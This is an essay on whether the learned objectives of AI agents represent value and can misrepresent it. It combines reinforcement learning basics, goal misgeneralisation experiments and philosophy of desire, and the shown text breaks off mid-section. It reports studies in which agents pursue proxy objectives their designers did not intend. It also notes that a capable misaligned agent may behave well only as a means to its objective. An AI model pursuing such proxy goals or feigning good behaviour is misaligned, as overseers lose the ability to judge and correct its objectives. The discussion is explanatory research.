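# Whether the learned objectives of AI agents represent value, and whether they can misrepresent it

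## What a learned objective is, and what it would mean for it to be mistaken

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some outcome. Chess programs are agents in this sense, as are systems that drive cars or carry out software projects. Engineers usually make an agent by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, with an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the network's behaviour scores well. Training leaves the network with internal states that steer it towards some outcomes and away from others. A state that helps to steer a system towards an outcome is a *goal state*, and whatever a system's goal states direct it towards is its *learned objective*.

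It is an open question whether a goal state represents an outcome as good or only pushes the system towards it. If it represents the outcome as good, it can be wrong, much as a person can be wrong in judging a mushroom to be nourishing. There is nothing for it to be wrong about if it only pushes the system. Deciding between these possibilities takes some vocabulary from the philosophy of mind and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error.

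### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in one situation and moves to a new one. At each step it receives a number, the *reward*, which may be positive, negative or zero. The agent cannot change the rule that determines the reward. It can influence its rewards only through its actions, as Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*. The agent's *policy*, its way of acting, maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions.

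For example, an agent might move through a maze one square at a time. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the square with the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. Researchers have built many such mazes. The one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also gives a reward of 1 for collecting the cheese, while Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also subtracted 0.1 for each move that did not reach the goal.

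*Return* is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ is the reward for the move after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that is set to 0.9 in the example. From a square beside the cheese, the next move can bring the whole reward, so the return is 1. From two moves away, the first move brings nothing and the second brings 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9. From three moves away the return is 0.81, and from d moves away it is 0.9 raised to the power d − 1.

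The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each situation, given how it behaves. For example, the square two moves from the cheese is worth 0.9 to an agent that walks straight there, but only 0.9³, or about 0.73, to one that always steps back first and so needs four moves. Value differs from reward. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which may bring no reward but has a high expected value because it is a step towards a drink that does.

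An agent starts out without these numbers and has to estimate them. Many systems do so with a *critic*, a part of the agent that estimates the value function, alongside an *actor*, the part that carries the policy. In the agents of Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the actor learns to choose actions that do well by the critic's estimates. The critic in turn learns from *prediction errors*, and the standard formula for these is the temporal-difference error:

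error = reward + discounted value of the next situation − value of the current situation

Suppose the critic's estimate for the square two moves away is 0.5, and its estimate for the square beside the cheese is 1, which is correct. The agent steps from the first square to the second and gets no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. A positive error means the old estimate looks too low, so the procedure raises it by some fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, 0.5 becomes 0.54, and further visits move it towards 0.9. Haas illustrates the idea with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60 per cent. Tuesday's figure is already a reason to lower Monday's, before the forecaster knows whether it rains on Saturday.

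The method corrects estimates using other estimates, so the error can be zero when both are wrong. If the critic had put the square beside the cheese at 0.56, the error on the same step would have been about zero, and the estimate of 0.5 would have stayed for the time being, although the true value was still 0.9. An actual reward corrects the estimate for the square beside the cheese only when the agent enters the cheese square, and the correction then spreads backwards. Whether an estimate is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether the agent registers an error, which bears on how far prediction errors indicate what an estimate is about.

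Some agents have no critic. Engineers can search among policies directly and keep those that earn the most reward, without estimating a value for any situation. An agent trained with a critic can usually run without it afterwards, since the actor alone chooses the actions.

### Why the objective can differ from the reward

Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high reward rather than installing the reward rule in the network, and more than one objective may be consistent with that behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls training ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions that occur in training. If every policy that is best for the second objective does very badly by the first under new conditions, an agent might perform perfectly in training and afterwards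 pursue the second objective with all its skill. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The paper proves that if each agent that is optimal in training is a possible result of a training method, then in such an ambiguous environment the method may produce one that misgeneralises.

The proof establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. Actual training methods favor some objectives over others that score equally well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the learned objective will tend to be a *proxy*, something that went along with reward in training but was easier to learn because it depended on simpler features or came up more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though humans care more about food and love.

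In one of their experiments, an agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for picking up keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, though it could use only half of them. In another experiment, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the target, so an observer who calls the gem a mistake is relying on an intention that the reward did not specify.

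Rewards from earlier in training can also shape an agent's objective. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained some of them on a different object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents kept favouring features of their first target after the second stage had stopped rewarding those features. The researchers then gave each object a single score per agent and fitted the scores on part of the data. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This is good evidence that the agents had stable objectives, but not that anything inside them resembled a score, since the scores are the researchers' summary of the agents' behaviour.

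The same caution applies to the term *behavioural objective*, which Langosco and colleagues use for the reward an agent appears to be maximising. An observer infers a behavioural objective from how the agent behaves, but two agents that behave alike might have different internal states, and a learned objective depends on what those states do.

### Content, accuracy and direction of fit

The *content* of a representation is what it conveys or is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are the information in its stories. Philosophers of mind mostly use the word in the second sense. On an influential account, the content of a perceptual experience consists of its *accuracy conditions*, which are how things must be for the experience to be correct.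 Someone who doesn't realize they are looking into a mirror may seem to see a red fish straight ahead when the fish is actually behind them. Their experience is inaccurate because it would be correct only if a red fish were straight ahead.

A state *misrepresents* when its content does not fit how things are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and sees it as a cat. The person's state is aimed at the paper, but its content requires a cat. Many philosophers hold that something must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation. But a thing can fail at its function without misrepresenting anything, as when a pineal gland fails to secrete melatonin.

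The critic's 0.5 looks inaccurate. Read as an estimate of expected return, it should match the expected return from that square, which is 0.9 for an agent that walks straight to the cheese. Rusanen and colleagues resist judging value estimates this way. They regard them as representations, but goal-directed ones, whose success lies in maximising reward rather than in describing the world correctly. In the maze, if the critic halved all its estimates, an agent choosing by reward plus discounted value would still take the shortest path, because every comparison between moves would come out the same. This doesn't make the halved estimates accurate, just as a speedometer that reads half the true speed is inaccurate even though it shows correctly which of two cars is faster. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of accurate estimates, and anyone who attributes accuracy conditions to them needs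 to explain why the number represents expected return and not merely a ranking.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have contrasted beliefs and desires by their *direction of fit*. Beliefs are like declarative sentences, which are true if the world already conforms to them. Desires are like imperative sentences, which are fulfilled when the world comes to conform to them. If Nora believes that there is tea in the cup and the cup is empty, her belief is false. If she desires tea and the cup is empty, her desire is unsatisfied but not false. The contrast is hard to define precisely, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do it. Some define it by what ought to conform to what, others by what tends to cause what.

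Three kinds of content matter for goal states. *Descriptive* content presents the world as being a certain way, as in "the cheese is two squares to the left". *Imperative* content directs the system to do or get something, as in "go to the cheese". An agent can comply with it or not, but it is neither true nor false. *Evaluative* content presents something as good or bad to some degree, as in "reaching the cheese would be good". It favours an outcome, as an imperative does, but it can also be inaccurate, as a description can. An estimate of expected return is at least descriptive, since it concerns how much reward will follow. It also has evaluative content only if, for the agent, being good is connected to bringing reward.

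### Three ways for a goal to be wrong

Calling an agent's goal "wrong" can mean that the agent doesn't achieve it. If a wall surrounds the cheese an agent is seeking, and the agent circles the wall until time runs out, the outcome its goal state steers it towards never comes about. This is a failure in the same way that an unsatisfied desire is, but it doesn't require anything in the agent to be inaccurate.

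Calling a learned objective mistaken can also mean that the agent misjudges how much an option will contribute to its goal. The critic makes this mistake when it estimates a square's value at 0.5 when it is actually 0.9, and so would an agent whose internal states ranked a long corridor above a short one. In both cases the agent misrepresents the option, though there may be nothing wrong with the goal itself.

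A learned objective can also be mistaken by representing something as good when it is not. An agent that hoards keys might have an internal state that represents having keys as good in itself. If keys are good only for opening chests, that state is inaccurate, however well the agent collects them. If the state merely drives the agent towards keys, the agent may behave in exactly the same way, but there is no inaccuracy. A goal state can therefore misrepresent value only if it has evaluative content and there is a standard of goodness independent of it. If the state made its own object good by favouring it, it could never be mistaken.

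AI researchers often use "the wrong goal" to mean a goal that differs from the one the designers intended, as Friedl and colleagues do when they define goal misgeneralisation. This difference is a relation between two objectives. It can matter a great deal for safety, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has got anything wrong by its own standards.

### Probes and steering

If different internal states can produce the same behaviour, observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine what its goal states are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that this problem grows with ability, because a capable system with a misaligned objective may behave well as a means to that objective. Researchers therefore also examine the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and action.

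A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information off that activity. To look for value in the maze agent, they would record its activity in thousands of positions, label each position with its true value, and fit a simple formula, often just a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the activity. If the formula also works on positions it was not fitted to, the information can be read from the activity, but the agent may not use it. The network may compute it as a by-product that no later step uses, or the probe may do part of the computing itself. Value in the maze is also 0.9 raised to the power d − 1, so a suitable probe for value could succeed even if the network tracked only the agent's distance from the cheese.

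*Steering* tests whether a network uses a representation. Researchers choose a direction in the network's activity, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across its numbers, add it while the network is running, and see how the behaviour changes. They can find a direction by taking the average activity when the cheese is in view and subtracting the average when it is not. If adding this direction makes the agent search for cheese in an empty maze, that activity has some influence on where the agent goes. Small networks suit this work well, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the goal representations of one of the maze networks from Langosco and colleagues, partly because its behaviour is easy to picture. Steering also has limits. Adding a direction too strongly can disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with how it normally works.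 Influence on behaviour also doesn't reveal the kind of content involved, since a state that presented the cheese as good and a state that commanded the agent to fetch it should both send the agent towards the cheese when researchers strengthen them.

### Three views of goal states

The question bears on moral status, or whether a system matters for its own sake. This is because, on some accounts, pleasure and suffering consist at least partly in states that present things as good or bad. An AI system with such states would meet one condition for faring well or badly on those accounts, though perhaps not the others.

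Philosophers have long disagreed about human desire in a similar way. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, identify two dominant conceptions of desire: as a state that motivates and as a positive evaluation. There are three views to consider for AI agents. The first is that goal states represent outcomes as good or bad, and misrepresent them when the outcomes are not as good or bad as represented. The second is that goal states have imperative content, meaning they are commands, which an agent can fail to carry out but which cannot be false. The third is that an agent can pursue an outcome capably and flexibly without representing value at all.

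## The view that goal states represent value and can get it wrong

On the view philosophers call the *guise of the good*, to want something is to see it as good. Lauria and Deonna observe that this idea goes back at least to Aristotle. If it holds for the goal states of AI agents, a learned objective can misrepresent something as good, as well as go unfulfilled.

The main argument for this view starts from what desires do for the people who have them. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, retells the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. He sees nothing worthwhile in doing so. He doesn't want the radios on, and turning them on serves none of his other ends, gives him no pleasure and relieves no discomfort. Now suppose that the smooth motion of the dial strikes him as pleasantly satisfying. His action then makes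 sense to him, even if he turns on exactly as many radios as before. The difference seems to be that he now represents the action as good in some respect, so a desire must be more than a disposition to act.

This argument works best for creatures to whom their own actions make sense. A maze agent could reach the cheese every time without its actions making sense to it, like the man in the original case. The argument supports the view that human desires represent value, and it indicates what an AI agent would need in order to have desires of the same kind. But it gives no reason to think that every agent that pursues an outcome has such desires.

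A desire that represents value can be judged by two standards, satisfaction and accuracy. *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?* (Grzankowski, 2025) illustrates them with the desire for a big piece of cake. Getting the cake satisfies the desire even if the cake is unhealthy and there is little good in having it, so goodness can't be part of what the person wants. Defenders of the guise of the good hold that wanting the cake consists in representing having it as good. On their view, getting the cake satisfies the desire, but the desire is accurate only if having the cake is good.

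### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory, as McCormack reports his view, holds that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. Only beliefs that come with a disposition to act count as desires, though the disposition may never be triggered. A feeling of longing may accompany the belief but isn't essential. The desire is inaccurate when the person has no such reason.

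Gregory's evidence is that desires respond to reasoning. Someone wants a coffee, remembers it would be their third before noon, infers it would make them feel sick, and stops wanting it. The same inference ought to remove a belief that they had a reason to drink the coffee. Gregory concludes that the desire is such a belief.

An artificial system could in principle meet this account, which requires belief but no body or feelings. Grzankowski takes belief to involve concepts. For example, a child can believe that grass is green before being able to think of anything as true. By the same reasoning, an agent would need some concept of a reason before it could believe that it had a reason. A small maze network is unlikely to have that concept. A language model is a better candidate because it can draw inferences from sentences about reasons. But a model could produce such sentences while other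 states determined what it did. In that case, the sentences would not express its desires in Gregory's sense, because the belief itself has to dispose the agent to act.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In papers of 1988 and 1996, the philosopher David Lewis argued that the strength of a desire cannot always match a belief about goodness. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hajek and Pettit (2004) describe his target as the thesis that a rational agent desires a proposition A exactly as much as she believes a related proposition, which for present purposes is that A is good:

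value of A = credence that A is good

Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. "Value" here means how strongly the agent wants A to be true, not expected return.

Let A be the proposition that Nora gets a certain job. She has no idea whether she will get it or whether getting it would be good, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. An honest friend on the hiring panel then tells her only that she will get the job or that getting it would be good, or both. Later she learns that she has got it. Each time, she lowers her credence in the possibilities ruled out by the news to zero and raises her credence in the rest proportionally.

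| Possibility | At the start | After learning "A or A is good" | After then learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence that A is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the equation held, Nora's desire for the job would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 on the friend's hint and fall back to 1/2 when the offer arrived. But learning that she has the job shouldn't change how much she values having it. Her desire depends on how good things would be in each way of getting the job, weighted by how likely that way is if she gets it:

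V(A) = Σ V(w) × C(w given A)

Here w ranges over the ways A could be true, V is value and C is credence. The offer rules out none of these ways and makes none of them better or worse, so V(A) should stay the same. Philosophers call this principle *Invariance*. The friend's hint shouldn't change V(A) either, since it rules out only a possibility in which Nora doesn't get the job. The credence changes but V(A) doesn't, so the two cannot always be equal.

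Hajek and Pettit reply that "good" may be indexical, like "here" or "now", so that what Nora believes when she believes the job is good depends partly on her state of mind. If "good" meant good in the light of what she now knows, for example, the hint would change which proposition the word picked out. The table follows one fixed proposition through all three stages, so it would no longer track the right belief. They argue that several ethical theories already treat "right" as indexical, and that some accounts treat "good" the same way. The reply is a problem for anyone who wants desires to be capable of error, because the more the standard of goodness shifts with the agent's own state, the less the agent can be wrong about it.

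Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Invariance and distinguish evaluative from non-evaluative propositions. They describe a possible world by a pair of states, one for the plain facts and one for what is good, and show that desire-as-belief can then be consistent with Invariance. Nora's case suggests why the distinction helps. Her friend's hint mixes a fact about the job with a claim about its value, and once she has heard it, getting the job becomes evidence against its being good. Had she learned only plain facts or only claims about value, getting the job and its being good would have stayed independent in her mind, and the equation would have held. But mixed news is common, and as long as "the job is good" stands for one fixed proposition, the numbers in the table don't change.

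Other critics reject one of the argument's premises. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that Invariance conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis assumed. In that formulation, the value of A is roughly how welcome the news of A would be, and news one already has is worth nothing. Giving up Invariance doesn't make the simple equation work, because they also refute the versions that allow only two levels of goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also considers the argument unsound, though he notes that most critics have accepted it and tried to limit its consequences.

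*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) gives the reply that matters most for AI agents. It replaces the credence that A is good with A's *expected goodness*, or how good things would be on average if A were true. Suppose the job is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. After the hint, Nora's credence that the job is good is 2/3, but this includes a possibility in which she doesn't get it. She gets the job in two equally likely possibilities, and it is good in only one of them, so its expected goodness is 1/2, as it is at the other two stages. Expected goodness also distinguishes how good a thing is from how likely it is to be good. Nora might be certain that a cup of tea would be slightly good and only half confident that the job would be wonderful, in which case credence alone would rank the tea first.

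Much of the view is therefore compatible with Lewis's result. A critic's value estimate resembles Broome's expected goodness, since it averages over what would follow if the agent were in a given square. Gregory's account is also compatible with the result if the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person believes the reason to be, and not on how confident they are that the reason exists. The argument doesn't apply to accounts on which a desire is not a belief.

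### Desires as appearances of value

Graham Oddie and others compare desire to perception. On Oddie's account, to want something is for it to seem good. McCormack, who defends a view of this kind, points to two similarities. Someone who sees a coffee cup has the cup immediately present in their experience, and can judge that it is there without inferring it from anything else. Someone who wants coffee is likewise aware of its flavour and reviving effects as good, and can judge on that basis that they have a reason to drink it. The desire is inaccurate if the coffee isn't good in the way it seems.

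An appearance can persist after a person has stopped believing it. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a person may still want a third coffee while believing that they won't enjoy it and will feel sick. McCormack uses such cases against Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons. We expect people to revise a belief promptly when they get strong evidence against it, but we don't expect their desires to change as quickly. If desires were beliefs, it would be hard to see why we should treat them so differently.

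Gregory can answer that some beliefs are stubborn too, and that beliefs about reasons are especially prone to irrationality. A disposition to act might make them even more stubborn. McCormack replies that Gregory would then need a separate explanation of how reasoning controls these dispositions, and that a main attraction of his theory was that it explained this control. The objection has some force, but McCormack allows that beliefs and desires differ here only in degree.

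Gregory's own objection is that perceptual appearances respond less to reasoning than desires do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and the lines go on looking unequal however firmly the viewer believes they are equal. Desires, by contrast, often fade on reflection. Beliefs can sometimes alter what people see, but Gregory thinks they do so in the wrong way. Telling someone that there are snakes nearby may make vines look more like snakes, but so may telling them that there are none, because the mere mention of snakes puts them on edge. But someone who no longer wants a coffee because they have just brushed their teeth can explain why.

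McCormack answers that beliefs, perceptions and imaginings describe the option, and that a separate capacity, which works through feeling, then picks out what is good or bad in it. Remembering the toothpaste changes the description from the taste of coffee to the taste of coffee mixed with mint, and the option no longer seems good. He finds the same pattern in ordinary perception. A visitor to a eucalyptus forest sees the round-leaved saplings and the long-leaved adult trees as different species. After a friend explains that the leaves change shape with age, she sees the saplings as young trees of the same species.

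The capacity can also fail to follow the evidence. It may respond readily to pleasure because of how the brain works, which would explain why bodily appetites are so stubborn. Or it may respond by mistake to an option that closely resembles something good. This explains both desires that yield to evidence and desires that don't, but it does so rather easily, because whenever a desire persists, one can suppose that the capacity misfired. The explanation needs some independent sign that it did. One would also expect a bare urge that represents nothing as good to be stubborn. Desires that resist evidence therefore count more against desire-as-belief than in favour of appearances of value.

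Whether an AI system could have such appearances depends on how much of the comparison with perception is essential. McCormack describes both desire and perception as rich in felt character. If desires must have felt character, a system without experiences has no desires. The rest of the structure is easier to build. An agent could predict the outcome of each option and have a separately trained component evaluate the prediction. New information would change the evaluation by changing the prediction, and the component could still give a high score to something that only resembled the outcomes it had learned to favour.

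### Valence as a measure of adaptive value

Peter Carruthers starts from the science of emotion. *Valence* is the positive or negative side of a state such as pleasure, pain or fear. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) holds that it represents *adaptive value*, roughly how much something helps or harms an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. He defends this view against philosophers who take valence to be a command.

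When a person meets a bear, their brain appraises the situation. This appraisal speeds up the heart, prepares the body to run or freeze, and gives the experience a negative valence. The valence and the urge to run are separate effects. Valence also lets people compare options they imagine, draws their attention to things that matter, and guides learning. For example, if an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises the value it has stored for apples.

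Carruthers argues that valence represents adaptive value. On his account, natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as food for the hungry and damage to the body, and learning extends it to whatever predicts them, so valence carries information about adaptive value. Because it carries this information, choosing the option with the most positive valence benefits an organism, which explains why valence has kept its role in decisions. On several theories of content, a state represents whatever it carries information about if carrying that information explains the state's role.

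On this view, valence can misrepresent value. Someone who wakes up vomiting after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. If a virus caused the vomiting, the disgust misrepresents harmless chicken as bad. This can happen without any concept of badness. Carruthers compares valence to the approximate number sense, which lets people and many animals register that one group is larger than another without any concept of number. Like an estimate, valence can be wrong by a little or a lot. Because the brain handles positive and negative valence in largely distinct networks, he thinks they are two magnitudes that people can weigh against each other, rather than one scale with zero in the middle.

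In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers then explains desire in terms of valence. When a person imagines an outcome, the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. Desires are therefore correct or incorrect, as beliefs are. He accepts that a desire also includes an automatic urge to act, whose function is to change the world, and that this urge has the direction of fit philosophers usually give to the whole desire. But people mainly weigh the valence when they decide.

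Carruthers's standard of correctness is adaptive value, which is an odd standard for goodness. A person might want to remain childless and be right that this would make their life better, even though the desire represents childlessness as more adaptive than it is. Carruthers suggests that a person's goals work like learned rewards, so that progress towards a goal feels good. This explains how such a desire arises, but not what makes it correct. Someone could accept that valence represents adaptive value and still deny that it represents what is good for the person.

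AI agents have no evolutionary history, so they would need a counterpart to adaptive value. Training is the obvious source of one, because it also preserves internal signals that carry useful information. An agent with a critic has part of the structure Carruthers describes, because it too learns from prediction errors. A network in which the sight of cheese directly produces movement towards it has only a counterpart to the urge.

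### Value estimates as evaluations

Reinforcement learning suggests a version of the view that could apply to both brains and machines. Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, in addition to representing how they are. This process, which Haas calls *valuation*, automatically assigns reward and value to sensations, objects, actions and plans, relative to the agent's goals. For example, coffee has a high value in the morning for someone who wants a productive day and a low value at night for someone who wants to sleep. The purpose of valuation is to select what to look at, what to remember and what to do.

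Some of the evidence comes from experiments that show a different image to each eye, which makes the viewer see the two alternate. People tend to see an image first, or for longer, if it has been paired with a reward. If it has been paired with a punishment, they tend to see the other image more. If rewards and punishments were just further information about an image, one might expect both to make it more prominent. People are also better at remembering to do something later when they will be paid for it, and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, are often worse at such tasks, though not every study finds this. These findings make it likely that reward affects selection throughout the mind. They are weaker evidence that anything in the mind represents the options as good, since a signal that merely boosted one image over the other could have the same effect.

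Haas's account allows for mistakes about value more readily than for mistakes about reward. Someone who grinds coffee beans without knowing that the kettle is broken, for example, has put too high a value on grinding them. Haas treats reward, the desirability that a state has in itself, as subjective, in that some people find coffee rewarding and others don't. If a mind's own assignment settles what is rewarding for it, that assignment cannot be mistaken, and the agent can be wrong only about the means to its ends. In an AI agent, reward usually comes from a rule that the researchers wrote, so the agent's internal states can at least differ from it. An animal has no such rule, so its brain must somehow derive reward from sensations such as the taste of an apple. De Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence of a further quantity, which would allow the signals themselves to be misleading.

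Haas does not go as far as claiming that valuation underlies all thought and perception. She points out that this claim becomes hard to test if one can describe any behaviour as maximising reward. The philosopher Chandra Sripada defends *valuationism*, the view that agents always act on the basis of value representations. The abstract of his University of Oslo talk, *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, describes these as roughly magnitudes, formed without concepts, of how good or bad each possible response is. Sripada thinks that this picture is emerging in both cognitive science and AI, and that it lets us criticise agents for representing value inaccurately. On this picture, a driver who reads a message instead of watching the road has overrated the message.

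The argument is weakest in its use of the word "every". *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* tries to answer the objections that several routes to action bypass value and that dissimilar systems in the mind don't share a single scale. Some AI agents plainly could have a route that bypasses value. For example, an actor that runs without its critic after training need not compare the values of its options. The critic's estimates helped produce the agent's objective but no longer guide its actions.

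### Whether value is in the content or in the attitude

Each of these accounts is a version of the *content view*, on which goodness, or something close to it, is part of what a state represents. On the rival *attitude view*, goodness belongs to how a desire represents its object. Grzankowski compares this to kicking a ball gently, where "gently" describes the kicking, not the ball. Similarly, a person who fears a dog might represent the dog in a fearful way without representing it as dangerous. An agent that wanted cheese would represent the cheese in a favouring way without representing it as good. Its desire might still be unfitting, but it would not misrepresent the cheese's value.

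Sergio Tenenbaum defends the attitude view of desire by comparing it with belief. To believe that grass is green is to take this to be true, but what one believes is about grass, not truth. He argues that desire is related to goodness in the same way. Grzankowski objects that the comparison shows only that goodness isn't part of what a person wants. Defenders of the content view already accept this, and they can still hold that wanting a thing consists in representing it as good.

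He is also unpersuaded by the usual argument on the other side. Loving a dog that threatens one's children seems to be a mistake, and a mistake seems to require taking the dog to be lovable when it isn't. But taking an umbrella when it rains is appropriate, though the act doesn't represent anything as prudent. A desire could be appropriate or inappropriate in the same way. *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes* offers a position in between, on which a felt positive or negative attitude itself represents an object as good or bad.

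Grzankowski proposes to settle the dispute by experiment, and uses a watch and an ant to show what to look for. The gear that drives a watch's minute hand varies with the hand's position, was designed to do so, and can fail to, but it is implausible that the gear represents that position. A desert ant keeps a running total of its distance and direction from the nest. If the nest isn't where it should be, the ant searches in widening loops and stops only when it finds the nest. Something in the ant seems to stand in for the absent nest, guiding both the search and the ant's check of whether it has found the nest. If the content view is right, there should be a similar stand-in for value, which different processes can use even when nothing valuable is present. On the attitude view, wanting is an operation that the system performs on its other representations, and it leaves no such stand-in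 for later processes to use.

Researchers could apply this test more directly to AI agents than to people, because they can record and alter a network's activity. In a maze agent, they might look for a signal that varies with value and check whether the agent uses it for more than one purpose, such as choosing a turn and deciding whether to keep searching when the cheese is out of sight. A network that only linked the sight of cheese to movement would fail the test. A critic does better on it during training, since its estimates guide changes to the actor and are also used to compute the prediction error.

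Finding such a signal would not settle what it represents. The ant's stand-in is plausibly about the nest because the search ends at the nest and not at a pebble. Researchers would need a similar way to tell whether a signal varies with value or only with distance from the cheese. Even if they found one, a reusable signal would be evidence against the attitude view but not against the view that goal states are commands, because several processes can use a stored command as easily as a stored evaluation.

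## The view that goal states are commands, which cannot be false

*Imperativism* is the view that pleasant and unpleasant states are commands. Its defenders developed it as a theory of valence, competing with the view, held by Carruthers and others, that valence represents how good or bad things are. If the goal states of AI agents are commands too, a learned objective can go unfulfilled or do harm, but it can't misrepresent anything as good.

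### More of this, less of this

Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, start from the difference between "Ben is closing the door" and "Ben, close the door!" The statement's function is to carry information, and a person who accepts it forms a belief. The order's function is to get Ben to do something, and he responds to it correctly by becoming motivated to do it. Barlassina and Khan Hayward hold that mental states divide in the same way. On their view, an experience is pleasant because it contains a command to get more of that same experience, and unpleasant because it contains a command to get less of it.

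In Barlassina and Khan Hayward's example, George has his hand under scalding water. One part of his pain describes a burning disturbance in his right hand, and this description gives the pain its burning quality. The other part is the command "less of this experience", which makes the pain unpleasant. The two parts can occur separately. One patient, whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that process touch, reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling when researchers aimed a laser at his left hand, but he couldn't say whether it was hot, cold or like a pinprick. Barlassina and Khan Hayward take this to be a command without a description. Carruthers points out that the patient placed the feeling somewhere between his fingertip and his shoulder, so he may still have represented something bad as happening in his arm.

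The view's main attraction is its account of motivation. Seeing an apple makes someone reach for it only if they also want an apple, whereas the unpleasantness of a toothache is enough to make them want to be rid of it. Commands have the function of moving people to act, so they seem able to do this without a further desire. Carruthers replies that valence moves people mainly by influencing their decisions, and that people could decide by comparing evaluations just as well as by comparing commands.

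Imperativists disagree about what the command concerns. Martínez (2022), in *Imperative transparency*, defends a version on which it concerns the body or the world, as in "less of this damage". Barlassina and Khan Hayward object that mild hunger directs a person to eat without being unpleasant, so a command of that kind can't be what makes a state unpleasant. On their account, the command is to get more or less of the experience itself, so only an agent with experiences could have one. A maze agent without experiences could still have a state with the content "get more cheese". That state would be imperative, but on their account it would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

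They also suggest that a state could come to have imperative content by having the biological function of bringing about what it commands. For example, an animal with an injured ankle tries different ways of walking and keeps the one that hurts least. Injuries vary so much that a fixed instruction would often be wrong, whereas the command "less of this" lets the animal find out what works. Training might give an AI agent's states similar functions. But Barlassina, in *Valence*, admits to being puzzled about why animals need commands about their experiences when they already have commands about the world, such as hunger's command to eat.

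### Disobedience, bad design and error

The command "more of this" can't be accurate or inaccurate, because it doesn't describe the world. Marathon runners who keep going through the pain disobey the command "less of this", but that doesn't show the command was incorrect.

A command can be bad without being false. If an engineer misreads a gauge and orders a safe bridge closed, the order causes needless delays and rests on a false belief, but it isn't false. Imperativists can treat Carruthers's example of disgust at harmless chicken similarly. On their view, the disgust commands a person to avoid food they could safely eat, so the system that produces it has failed at its function without misrepresenting anything.

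The same reasoning applies to the agent that hoarded keys. If its goal state has only the content "get more keys", any inaccuracy would have to be in some other state, such as an estimate of how many chests remain.

Barlassina argues that the unpleasantness of a burning mouth is better explained as a command than as an evaluation. A person who has eaten a hot pepper gulps down milk while knowing that their mouth is undamaged. If the unpleasantness consisted in representing bad damage in the mouth, Barlassina argues, this knowledge should have stopped them. But the case doesn't show that the unpleasantness is a command, because an evaluation could persist despite what the person knows, as other appearances do. Someone on a glass floor high above a street may step back although they know that the glass will hold.

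### Signals that both describe and direct

A state may also be a description and a command at once. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can direct what to buy or describe what someone has bought. Millikan argues that some representations do both at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations.

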